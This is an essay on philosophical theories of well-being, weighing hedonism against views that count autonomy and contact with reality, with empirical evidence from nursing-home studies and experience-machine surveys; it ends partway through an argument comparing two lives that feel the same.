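# What benefits a person: pleasure, autonomy and theories of well-being

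## What it means to benefit a person

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. "Welfare" means the same. Both words also apply to lives that go badly, so someone in unending agony has a very low level of well-being rather than none. In everyday speech well-being often means health, but the philosophical notion is broader, since a healthy person can be lonely, bored or miserable. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what well-being consists in, and the disagreement matters to anyone who wants to benefit somebody else.

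Something benefits a person if it makes her well-being higher than it would otherwise have been, and harms her if it makes it lower. Suppose that Maria's knee is wearing out and her brother pays for a year of physiotherapy. By December she can't walk as far as she could in January, but without the exercises she would no longer be able to climb the stairs. Her brother has benefited her even though her knee got worse, because her year went better than it would have without his help. If a public clinic was about to offer her the same exercises for free, then on this definition he did not benefit her. And if the clinic offered an operation that would have cured her, and she turned it down because of his plan, he harmed her.

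### Good in itself, good as a means, and good in other ways

Physiotherapy is good for Maria only as a means. If it had not helped her knee and she had not enjoyed it, she would have gained nothing from it. Brad Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, gives money, medicine and sleep as other examples. Theories of well-being are about what is good in itself for a person, which means good for them apart from anything it leads to.

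To find out whether a thing is good in itself or only as a means, one can imagine it without its usual effects. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood pictures a lottery winner who immediately loses every penny in a foolish investment, and a person with no teeth who sees the dentist twice a year. Neither seems to gain anything. A stricter test compares two cases that differ in only one respect. Heathwood imagines Giles, who lies in a coma and dies two days later. In one case the rest of his body is perfectly healthy, and in the other he has a slightly bruised kidney. Heathwood is confident that Giles is no better off with the healthy kidney, and concludes that health is good only as a means. If Giles instead wakes for a few moments and is happy to see his family, Heathwood is inclined to think, though less confidently, that this does him some good.

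One weakness of the test is that it relies on judgement about odd cases. Another is that lives that differ in one good usually differ in others, so the extra value may come from a good other than the one being tested. Hooker therefore adds a second step, asking whether some other good could explain the difference.

What is good for a person can also differ from what is morally good. Heathwood describes Korva, a student who gives up factory-farmed meat because she has come to think it indefensible. She enjoys her meals less, her friends tease her, and her health suffers. If the moral case against such meat is strong, giving it up makes her life morally better but worse for her. Both kinds of goodness differ from what is good for the world. Heathwood (2014) points out in *Subjective theories of well-being* that some people think it good that a beautiful thing exists even if nobody will ever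 see it, and that one might think the world is no better when wicked people prosper.

In *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon also distinguishes the life that is best for someone from the life most worth choosing. A man who drops a cherished ambition to help his family may choose rightly, and may even have more joy and less stress than the ambition would have brought him. Scanlon thinks the man's life may still be worse for him, because he misses out on what he would have accomplished. A reader who thinks that only experience affects well-being will reject that conclusion.

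### Three families of theory

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three families, and this division is now standard.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly, for the enjoyment of a good book or a child's happiness as much as for food and sex. Part of the view's appeal is that agony is bad for the person in it because of how it feels. Another reason for hedonism, listed in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), is that it is hard to see how something could affect me if I never feel its impact. The standard difficulty for hedonism is deception. Scanlon considers a man who is happy only because he does not know that his seemingly devoted friends are artful deceivers. Scanlon believes that this life is worse for the man than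 an equally happy life among true friends. A hedonist must deny this if the deception never affects how the man's life feels.

On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They must actually get it, not just believe they have. This accounts for the case of the false friends, since the man wanted real ones. It also ties a person's good to what that person cares about, which many philosophers take to be a condition on any sound theory. But people also have desires about things far outside their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of him again. If the fulfilment of any desire is a benefit, the recovery made Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible.

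Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires about one's own life. Parfit gives the example of a parent in exile who can get no news of his children. On the restricted theory, it is not bad for him if an avalanche kills one of them, but it is bad for him if their lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much, because a fan's desire for a distant team to win is not about the fan's own life, yet the team's winning seems to be good for the fan.

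Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. This view allows list theorists to criticise what people want. John Rawls imagined a man whose great desire is to count blades of grass, and Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. A desire theorist may have to accept that counting grass is best for him, but a list theorist can deny it. The view is harder to defend when people don't care about the goods on the list. Heathwood describes Henry, who masters a textbook on insects because a philosophy book recommended knowledge as a basic good. Henry has no interest in what he learned and no use for it, and it is hard to believe that his life is any better. Such cases lead some philosophers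 to hybrid theories, in which how much one factor adds to well-being depends on another. For example, knowledge might count only when the knower enjoys it.

List theorists also disagree about what belongs on the list. Hooker's list contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Guy Fletcher (2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but not autonomy.

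### Listing what is good and explaining why

A theory of well-being can list the things that are good for people, or it can explain what makes them good. Fletcher, who takes the distinction from Roger Crisp, compares the Ten Commandments with the theory that an act is wrong because God forbids it. The commandments list wrong acts, while the theory explains why they are wrong and could be true whatever was on the list. Fletcher argues that hedonism belongs with the objective list theories, as a list with one item, and that desire theories are explanatory, since their list would be whatever each person wants.

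Two people can therefore agree on what is good for us and disagree about why. Both may hold that only pleasure is good for us, one because it is pleasant and the other because we want it. Parfit asks whether deception is bad for people because they do not want it, or whether they do not want it because it is bad for them. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, prefers the second kind of answer, since people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, not the other way round.

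Heathwood leans the other way because of the case of Ira, a happy, self-sufficient man who kept up friendships through his twenties because others had told him he should. Ira took no pleasure in company and never needed his friends for anything. Heathwood judges that the friendships did Ira no good, and infers that friendship benefits people only because they want or enjoy something about it. A defender of friendship can answer that Ira's relationships were not friendships if friendship requires some warmth towards the friend, a possibility Heathwood raises in a note.

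The distinction matters for autonomy, which means directing one's life by one's considered values, among real options and free of control by others. Almost everyone agrees that autonomy is usually good for people. Suppose a woman would gladly let her sister make all her decisions. If autonomy is good only because people enjoy it, she loses nothing so long as she is as happy under her sister's direction. If it is good because people want it, she also loses nothing, since she does not want it. If it is good in itself, whatever her attitude towards it, she gives up part of her good without noticing.

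### The question, and the order of the decisions

A helper can often act without choosing a theory of well-being. Relieving a child's toothache is a benefit on every theory, and, as the Happier Lives Institute observes, a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well by any plausible standard. The choice matters when a person has some of these things but not others. Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life trying to find out how a child disappeared. She dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. Her pleasures were the same as if she had succeeded. Whether her failure made her life worse for her depends on which theory is correct.

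The case raises the general question of whether a person's good consists only of experience or also includes running one's own life successfully. Running one's life successfully here means choosing and pursuing one's own aims and achieving them through one's own activity. Scanlon holds that any plausible account of well-being must include both enjoyment and success in worthwhile aims, whereas a hedonist account needs only enjoyment.

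1. Can anything benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience? The claim that nothing can is the experience requirement. If it is true, the sleuth's failure did not harm her.
2. What exactly is the successful exercise of autonomy? The sleuth chose her aim freely and worked hard at it, so choosing, trying and succeeding need separate treatment.
3. Is the exercise of autonomy good in itself, or good only as a means to pleasure and other goods?
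4. If pleasure and autonomy are both good in themselves, does each add its own share to a life, or does the worth of one depend on the presence of the other?
5. How much of one makes up for a loss of the other, and how could anyone measure either?
6. Does the same account hold for infants, for people with advanced dementia and for animals?
7. When may a helper override someone's choice, and how far should a helper trust a preference that manipulation or hardship has shaped?

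The order matters because we have to say what autonomy is before we can decide whether it is more than a route to pleasure, and we have to decide that before we can weigh it against pleasure. The last decision also requires moral premises from outside the theory of well-being because, as Fletcher notes, the fact that something is good for you does not imply that other people may force it on you.

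### Does ethics need the concept at all?

Scanlon doubts that the concept of well-being deserves this much attention. He argues that it plays very little role in a person's own thinking. If asked why he listens to music, he can answer that he enjoys it, and it would be true but strange to add that a life with enjoyment in it is a better life. He thinks enjoyment, friendship and success are each worth having without any appeal to well-being, which is only the name for what they make up together. He also doesn't think we treat our own well-being as a single account in which gains cancel losses, because giving up comfort now for health later still feels like a sacrifice.

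Scanlon grants that the concept of well-being matters more to a benefactor, who acts for another person's sake and so has reason to ask what would benefit that person. But he thinks a friend may have good reason to help someone become a labour organiser even though the career will leave her worse off. He also thinks that we owe strangers specific help, such as the relief of pain, and that no general duty to promote their well-being underlies this. Raffaele Rodogno (2007) explains in *On the Importance of Well-being* that Scanlon's argument threatens a reason many people have for thinking that well-being matters in ethics, which is that it matters to the person whose well-being it is.

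Crisp replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the remark about music sounds strange only because everyone already knows that enjoyment makes a life better. It would not be strange if said to an ascetic. He also thinks that people do weigh one part of their good against another, as when someone is offered a highly paid job far from friends and family. People who help others have to do the same, because even if our duties to others are all specific, we cannot always fulfil them all, and then we must compare the benefits we could provide.

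On this last point Crisp seems to have the better argument. A doctor weighing extra months of life against the pain of treatment needs some view of which would be better for the patient; separate duties to relieve pain and to prolong life are not enough. Jennifer Hawkins (2021), in *Theory without Theories*, holds that no concept matters more than well-being for clear thinking about medical ethics. Scanlon's doubt about theory is harder to answer. He doubts that any general theory will determine how much enjoyment counts against success in one's aims, because the answer depends on the person's goals and circumstances. Crisp sees no reason why Scanlon's own list of goods could not be developed to help with such choices, but he does not say how much weight each good should have.

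## The case for counting only experience

Hedonists give the simplest account of what is good for a person. On their view, running our own lives benefits us only if it brings pleasure or prevents pain. Epicurus held a similar view in antiquity, and Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill built utilitarianism on it. This view differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes the opening of Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which asserts that pleasure and pain govern both what we do and what we ought to do. But a hedonist about well-being can accept that people want many things besides pleasure.

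### What pleasure is

Accounts of what makes an experience a pleasure are of two main kinds. On felt-quality accounts, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. On attitude accounts, it is a pleasure because the person having it likes it or wants it.

Felt-quality accounts are closer to common sense. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, points out that we seem to hate a headache because it hurts, not the other way around. The main objection is that pleasures don't seem to have a feeling in common. Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach with the pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day, and finds no similarity in how they feel.

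One reply is that the two sensations differ but the pleasantness that goes with them is the same. Another is that we are poor judges of our own experience. Bramble borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, who describes living with a refrigerator that whines. After a while you stop noticing the noise, and you don't realise it was making you miserable until the compressor cuts out. If people can miss something like that, they might also miss a feeling that all pleasures share.

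Attitude accounts avoid the objection because you can have the same attitude of liking toward very different sensations. For Feldman, the taste of salty peanuts is a pleasure if you are pleased to be having it. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, explains pleasure through desire instead. A sensation is pleasant if, while you have it, you want to be having it for its own sake. Taking pleasure in a state of affairs is wanting it to be so and believing that it is. A football fan can therefore take pleasure in a victory that never happened, if she believes it did. Heathwood concludes that the best versions of hedonism and the desire theory are the same theory, on which well-being consists in believing that you are getting what you want.

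The meaning of "only experience counts" depends on whether we accept an attitude account or a felt-quality account of pleasure. Suppose a swimmer is indifferent to the cold of the water and then comes to want it for its own sake. On an attitude account, the cold becomes a pleasure and her well-being rises, even if the water feels the same as before. Bramble thinks hedonists should reject this, because the best reason for being a hedonist is that nothing can benefit us without changing how our lives feel. A defender of attitude accounts might answer that wanting something has a feeling of its own. But then all pleasures may share a feeling, which would remove the main objection to felt-quality accounts.

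### Adding up pleasures

Bentham thought we could measure pleasures. He listed several things to consider when choosing an act, such as how certain a pleasure is and whether more will follow it, but the size of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. In the usual version of his calculation, we multiply intensity by duration for each pleasure and pain, add up the pleasures and subtract the pains.

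Suppose Tom rates his Saturday afternoon on a scale from −10 for agony to 10 for bliss. He gardens for three hours at 4, has backache for half an hour at −6, and talks to an old friend for half an hour at 8:

(3 × 4) + (½ × −6) + (½ × 8) = 12 − 3 + 4 = 13

If Tom had gone to a concert, he would have had two hours of music at 7, an hour in traffic at −2 and an hour at 0, for a total of 12. He was slightly better off in the garden, though he would have enjoyed the music much more than the digging.

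The sum makes sense only if an hour at 8 is worth exactly two hours at 4, and if there is a true zero. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, accepts that pleasures and pains each have such magnitudes in principle. He needs only the claim that the good of a pleasure can be weighed against the bad of a pain, and does not assume that pleasure and pain lie on one scale of feeling.

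Simply adding up pleasure over a lifetime has a strange consequence, which Roger Crisp illustrates with a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasure but can last as long as you like. If Haydn's life averages 5 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's total passes Haydn's after 38,500 years. Few people would choose the oyster's life, however long it lasted.

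### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who know both well. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, the one they would keep is the higher pleasure. Mill believed that such judges prefer the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination to those of mere sensation, so no quantity of the oyster's pleasure could make up for losing Haydn's.

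Critics have long charged that Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures abandons hedonism. Suppose people who know both pleasures prefer reading Sophocles to any amount of sunbathing. If they prefer it because it is more pleasant, the difference is only one of quantity, and enough sunbathing should outweigh it. If they prefer it because it is nobler, then something other than pleasantness makes a life better. Mill can reply that pleasures are still the only things on his list of goods, but he gives up the claim that pleasantness alone explains how good they are. That is a large concession, because if nobility can make one pleasure better than another, an opponent will ask why nobility, or autonomy, should count only when it comes with a pleasure.

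Feldman imagines Porky, a man who spends many years happily having sex with pigs and has no friends, no knowledge and no pain. Heathwood accepts that Porky is well off, and suggests that we resist this conclusion because we confuse well-being with other things Porky lacks, such as dignity or achievement. Bramble finds the conclusion too hard to accept, and gives two reasons why Porky is badly off even if hedonism is true.

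The first is that bodily pleasures are easy to notice but not especially pleasant. They come on suddenly and in a particular part of the body. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly and draw our attention elsewhere, so they may be more pleasant than we notice. This is possible, but if we are such poor judges of our own pleasures, we are also poor judges of which lives are the most pleasant, and a hedonist who wants to help others has little evidence to act on.

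Bramble's other reason is that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a whole life if it repeats an earlier one. Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive, while each friendship or novel brings something new. Heathwood objected that Porky could vary his farms, animals and equipment. Bramble answers that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures. The principle also implies that a woman's enjoyment of her morning coffee does her no good in itself if it is exactly like yesterday's. Bramble accepts this but says such pleasures are still useful because they refresh us and keep us going. A similar principle about pain would be very hard to believe, since the hundredth identical migraine seems as bad as the first. A hedonist who follows Bramble has to explain why pleasure and pain differ in this way.

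### The experience requirement

Bramble finds the experience requirement compelling because something that never changes how your life feels does not seem to reach you at all. He knows that many philosophers don't share this intuition, so he also gives an argument:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience, it could do so after their death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after their death.
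3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience.

To support the second premise, Bramble points to artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who suffered greatly and despaired because hardly anyone valued their work. Both became very famous after they died. He argues that if posthumous success could benefit them, their lives would not have been so unfortunate after all, yet we still think of their lives as tragic. He concedes that posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he can't think of a principled reason why they would always be slight.

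The first premise is easier to attack. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is alive, if benefits don't depend on experience. One answer comes from a version of the desire theory that Heathwood discusses. Suppose a man spends most of his life wanting rock music at his fiftieth birthday party, but by the week before it he wants easy listening. Playing rock does not seem to benefit him. A desire theorist can explain this by saying that getting what you wanted benefits you only if you still want it at the time. This condition also excludes benefits after death, because the dead want nothing, and it makes no reference to experience.

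Someone who thinks that autonomy is good in itself has a similar answer. Only a living person can choose aims and achieve them through their own activity. Van Gogh's later fame was not his activity, so someone with this view can deny that it benefited him and still hold that activity can benefit people without changing how they feel. Bramble's argument therefore works better against theories that count fame or any fulfilled desire as a benefit than against theories that count autonomy.

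Even if the experience requirement is true, hedonism does not immediately follow, because pleasure might benefit a person only when it comes with something else, such as real fame. Bramble replies that, on that view, a man could lose his fame without knowing it and be worse off even though he kept the pleasure, which the requirement rules out.

It is harder to explain why pleasure should be the only kind of experience that counts, which Bramble takes for granted. Richard Kraut, in his 2018 book *The Quality of Life*, argues that well-being consists in the quality of a person's experience but that pleasantness is only one part of that quality. On such a view, Haydn's life could be better than the oyster's because his experience was so much richer. Uriah Kriegel discusses a related intuition about zombies, imagined beings that behave as we do but feel nothing. Their lives do not seem to go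 well or badly for them. Kriegel weighs several explanations and finds drawbacks in all of them. The intuition supports a special role for consciousness in well-being, but not for pleasure in particular.

These views matter for autonomy because we also experience making up our own minds and carrying out our plans. A follower of Kraut could say that this experience is good for a person even when it isn't pleasant, as when someone struggles alone with a hard decision. But she would still have to say that whether the plan really succeeds does not affect the person's well-being, so long as the experience is the same.

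### Being left cold, and having only one good

Another argument for hedonism starts from the idea that nothing can benefit a person who is indifferent to it. Peter Railton gave the best-known version of this idea in 1986, arguing that what is good for someone must be able to engage her, at least if she were rational and aware. Henry, who mastered the textbook on insects without any interest in it, is a problem for theories that count knowledge as a benefit. Hedonism seems much less vulnerable to this objection, since it is hard to enjoy something and not care about it at all.

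Whether a pleasure can leave you cold depends on the account of pleasure. On an attitude account it cannot, because your liking it is what makes it a pleasure. On a felt-quality account it might, since an ascetic could feel the pleasantness of a hot bath and be completely indifferent to it. Bramble therefore treats the resonance constraint, the idea that what benefits you cannot leave you cold, as one of the three main objections to hedonism. A hedonist has trouble relying fully on both the experience requirement, which favours felt-quality accounts, and the resonance constraint, which favours attitude accounts. The constraint also gives no support to hedonism over desire theories, since people can care about things that never affect their experience.

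The last argument is that hedonism is simple. Someone who defends a theory with five goods has to explain why these five belong on the list and how much of one makes up for a loss of another. A hedonist avoids both questions, but still has to compare pleasures with pains. Nelson, who defends the version of hedonism in which every pleasure counts and we add them up, makes simplicity his main positive reason for accepting it. But he treats it only as a tiebreaker, so he first has to show that hedonism is at least as plausible as its rivals. People who are sure that deception can harm someone who never finds out will not accept that it is.

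### Why a hedonist can prize autonomy

Nelson lists autonomy among the things that make no difference in themselves to how well a life goes, but he can still consider it important for its effects on experience. People usually know best what they enjoy, so they tend to be happier when they choose for themselves. Taking orders is often unpleasant, and making one's own plan work is satisfying. Control also lets people leave a job or a marriage that makes them miserable.

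A hedonist can explain why people value running their own lives for its own sake. Bramble quotes Henry Sidgwick's remark that artists get intense pleasure from creating only if they forget about the pleasure while they work. Similarly, a woman who cares about making her own decisions may enjoy making them more than one who does so to feel good. So by a hedonist's standards, people may be better off if they treat autonomy as more than a means to pleasure.

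Part of this explanation can be tested. If the hedonist is right about why we value autonomy, people should generally feel better when they have more control.

### The nursing-home experiments

The most famous test took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, who reported it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), suspected that residents were declining partly because they had no decisions to make. They picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the administrator gave a talk stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves. Residents there were free to make choices, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

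The researchers measured happiness a week before the talks and three weeks after. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Residents on the fourth floor also became more alert and active.

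These figures cover only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51 per cent. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, adds that the researchers assigned treatments to whole floors rather than to individual residents, so one floor may have had kinder staff or more sunlight. It is also unclear which part of the treatment worked. An encouraging talk or a plant might cheer people up without giving them much control.

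Eighteen months later, nurses' ratings and health measures suggested that the benefits had lasted. By then, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group. But Rodin and Langer had miscalculated the statistical significance of this difference, and they published a correction a year later. In an exchange between psychologists that McKelvie (2014) reproduces, Christopher Green reports that the test statistic fell from 3.14 to 1.74, which means that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 8 per cent of the time. The numbers are too small to establish an effect on deaths or to rule one out, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect.

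Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment at about the same time with forty residents of a retirement home. Students visited three groups of residents over two months. The first group decided when the visits would happen and how long they would last, the second had no say but knew in advance when the students would come, and the third got the visits unannounced. A fourth group got no visits. The first two groups did about equally well, and better than the other two. Control over the visits therefore seems to have added little to the benefit of knowing when to expect them.

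In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that, in the two to three and a half years after the visits ended, the residents who had gained most from them had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the others had stayed about the same. A hedonist can explain this easily, since losing something you have come to look forward to is often worse than never having had it. The result is a warning to helpers, since a few good months followed by a steep decline may be no benefit overall.

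### Surveys and choices

Most of the other evidence comes from surveys, many of them inspired by self-determination theory. Its founders, Ryan and Deci, hold in *On Happiness and Human Potentials* (2001) that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. They treat autonomy as a cause of well-being, not as part of its definition. Other psychologists, including Carol Ryff, count autonomy as a component of well-being, so their measures guarantee some link between the two. A fair test of hedonism has to measure well-being only by how people feel or how satisfied they are.

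The results so far suggest that autonomy matters to well-being outside the West, though some researchers have questioned this, as Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017) explain in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) combined many studies of how far other people support someone's basic needs, which include competence and relationships as well as autonomy. They found a strong link with happiness and life satisfaction that was broadly stable across cultures. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) looked at felt autonomy itself in 90 reports on schoolchildren. Psychological well-being was higher in children who felt more autonomous and lower in those whose need for autonomy went unmet.

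*Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024), which drew on data from 126,423 people across cultures, reports a correlation of 0.30 between parents' support for autonomy and their children's well-being. This is a moderate correlation. Variation in parental support is associated with about 9 per cent of the variation in well-being.

People can have more control without having more options. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a table with six jams went on to buy one, against 3 per cent of those who stopped at a table with twenty-four. Many people took this to show that too much choice puts us off. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues pooled fifty experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero, with wide variation between experiments. Alexander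 Chernev and colleagues found in 2015 that large selections do cause problems in some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. These experiments are about purchases, so they are weak evidence about how well whole lives go, but they fit the hedonist's view that an extra option is worth having only when it leads to better experiences.

### What the evidence can show

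A correlation between autonomy and happiness does not show that autonomy makes people happy. Cheerful people may take charge of their lives more readily, or feel more in control than they are. Good health and money may bring both happiness and control. When people rate both their own autonomy and their own happiness, their mood that day can affect both ratings. Slemp and colleagues found that some effects shrank as the time between measurements grew. This could be because mood explains part of the link, or because the effects fade.

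Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. In *Characterizing Perceived Control Over Daily Stress*, Cerino, Mogle and colleagues (2021) interviewed 1,047 adults by telephone on eight consecutive days, and repeated the interviews about nine years later. People were in a better mood on days when they had more control over stressful events. This compares each person with herself, so the result can't be due to cheerful people having more control in general. But a minor problem is both easier to control and less upsetting than a serious one, so control may not be what improved their mood.

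Autonomy probably often makes people happier, although the best-known experiments are weak and the surveys leave the size of the effect uncertain. This helps hedonists, who need to explain why people care so much about running their own lives. But it does not show that autonomy is good only as a means, because something can be good in itself and also make people happy.

To find out whether autonomy has value of its own, we would need to compare two lives that feel the same and differ only in autonomy. Suppose Ruth and Edna live on the fourth floor of the nursing home, and each has a plant. Ruth learns how much water hers needs and keeps it alive. Edna overwaters hers, and whenever it dies, a nurse replaces it overnight with one that looks the same. Edna never finds out, and she is as proud and happy as Ruth.

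For a hedonist, Ruth and Edna are equally well off. The nurse would have no reason, for Edna's sake, to teach her to look after a plant, unless Edna would enjoy the lessons or might discover the truth. Many people will think that Ruth has something Edna lacks, and that having it is good for Ruth. A hedonist can reply that we are used to deceptions being discovered, and that this makes us uneasy even about one that never will be. That may explain some of the unease. But if Ruth is better off, hedonism is false, and so is any other view on which only experience counts.

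## Testing the experience-only view with the experience machine

Ruth's and Edna's lives feel the same and differ only in the fate of a plant. The best-known argument against the experience-only view makes the difference as large as it can be. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and you would seem to be making a friend or finishing a great novel. Every two years you would come out briefly to pick more experiences from a large library. Inside, you would not know about the tank. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out. In a 1989 version, Nozick made this a choice for the rest of your life.

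If only experience affects well-being, plugging into the machine seems likely to benefit us greatly. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, and he gave three reasons. First, we want to do things, such as write a novel, and not merely feel as if we had done them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or witty, because she has no character at all. Third, the machine confines us to a world that people have made and cuts us off from any deeper reality.

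Nozick then imagined machines that would meet some of these complaints. A transformation machine makes you brave or witty before you plug in. A result machine produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. He found these machines no more attractive, and thought it most disturbing that they live our lives for us.

The experience machine is a problem for hedonism, for Kraut's view that the quality of experience is what counts, and for Heathwood's view that well-being consists in believing you are getting what you want. Ordinary desire theories seem to avoid this problem, since most people want real friends and real achievements. But some people would love to plug in, and a desire theorist may have to accept that the machine is best for them. Nozick would reject this conclusion, because he thought that contact with reality is valuable whether or not we want it, and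 that we want it because it is valuable.

### From refusing to plug in to a claim about well-being

Nozick's argument is most plausible as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Most people would refuse to plug in for life, even if the machine offered them better experiences than they would otherwise have.
2. The best explanation of this is that something besides experience is good for them in itself.
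3. So something besides experience is probably good for people in itself.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi prefers this version to one that treats the refusals as proof, because something is not necessarily valuable just because most people value it.

The first premise has good support. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (about 84 per cent) preferred reality.

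The second premise is much weaker, because people can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with their own well-being. Some of Weijers's students said they had responsibilities to others. Korva gave up meat knowing that it made her life worse for her, and someone might likewise refuse the machine knowing that this made their own life worse. Others, about a third of those who chose reality, gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as the worry that the machine might break down. Weijers attributed the choices of another 10 per cent to overactive imagination because they found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that this is unfair, since the artificiality of life on the machine is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

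In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the instructions better than other people, and Buscicchi reports the results. Among people who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others resisted the story or added to it. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine, and were only slightly more consistent than everyone else.

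The technology also affects people's answers. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with an experience pill in 2018, the share of people who would accept the offer rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The increase may help hedonists, since it suggests that tanks and electrodes were putting people off. It fits Nozick's explanation at least as well, because more people accept extra pleasure when they don't have to give up reality to get it. As Buscicchi points out, the pill changes how you feel about the world but leaves you living in it, so you would still see your friends and do your job.

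### Learning that you are already plugged in

Many critics think the refusals come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment described in Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. Only about 10 per cent did, although random assignment meant that about half should have wanted the other gift, whatever their tastes.

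In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment to test whether the same bias affects judgements about the machine. He asked students with no background in philosophy to imagine a stranger at the door telling them that they had been on an experience machine all their lives by mistake, and asking whether they wanted to unplug. He used three versions of the story, with 24 students for each. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when the stranger said nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

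De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. He makes a similar case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also suggests that people dislike the risk of an unfamiliar life.

Both Weijers and Buscicchi compare the 13 per cent who chose prison with the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's machine. The contrast is striking, but Nozick had asked readers not to compare the machine with dire alternatives, and prison is one. The Monaco version is more informative. A millionaire artist's life is presumably more pleasant than a student's, so unplugging offered both reality and more pleasure, yet half the students refused. That result is hard to explain both for Nozick and for anyone who thinks that people care only about pleasure.

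Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the students might not have wanted to lose their friends. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested this objection on American online workers. He offered them a permanent place on a machine that would provide improved versions of everyone they liked. Of 140 people, 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He told a second group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group would accept. Attachment to particular people apparently explains much of our reluctance to use the machine. A hedonist can agree, since reality would be lonelier, and so less pleasant, after everyone else had left.

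Another drawback of De Brigard's reversal is that status quo bias now favours the machine. In his 2013 paper, Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking about a stranger, Boris, who discovers that he has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told 77 students to ignore the effects on other people and asked what would be best for Boris himself; 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that a relatively unbiased version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience counts.

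He may be conceding too much to the hedonist. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's life on the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone can think reality is good for Boris in itself and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results suggest that people weigh the two, because many more participants chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Nearly half of Weijers's students thought the real life was better for Boris even though he would enjoy it much less.

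### Two lives that feel the same

A fairer test would offer no extra pleasure and ask nobody to leave the life they have. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) proposes comparing two lives that feel the same throughout, instead of asking whether we would plug in. Suppose Anna fails an exam, learns the cello, marries and grows old. Bea's life feels exactly like Anna's at every moment, but she spends it plugged into the machine, and nobody depends on her or misses her.

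1. Anna's life is better for her than Bea's life is for Bea.
2. If only experience affects well-being, Anna's life is not better for her than Bea's is for Bea.
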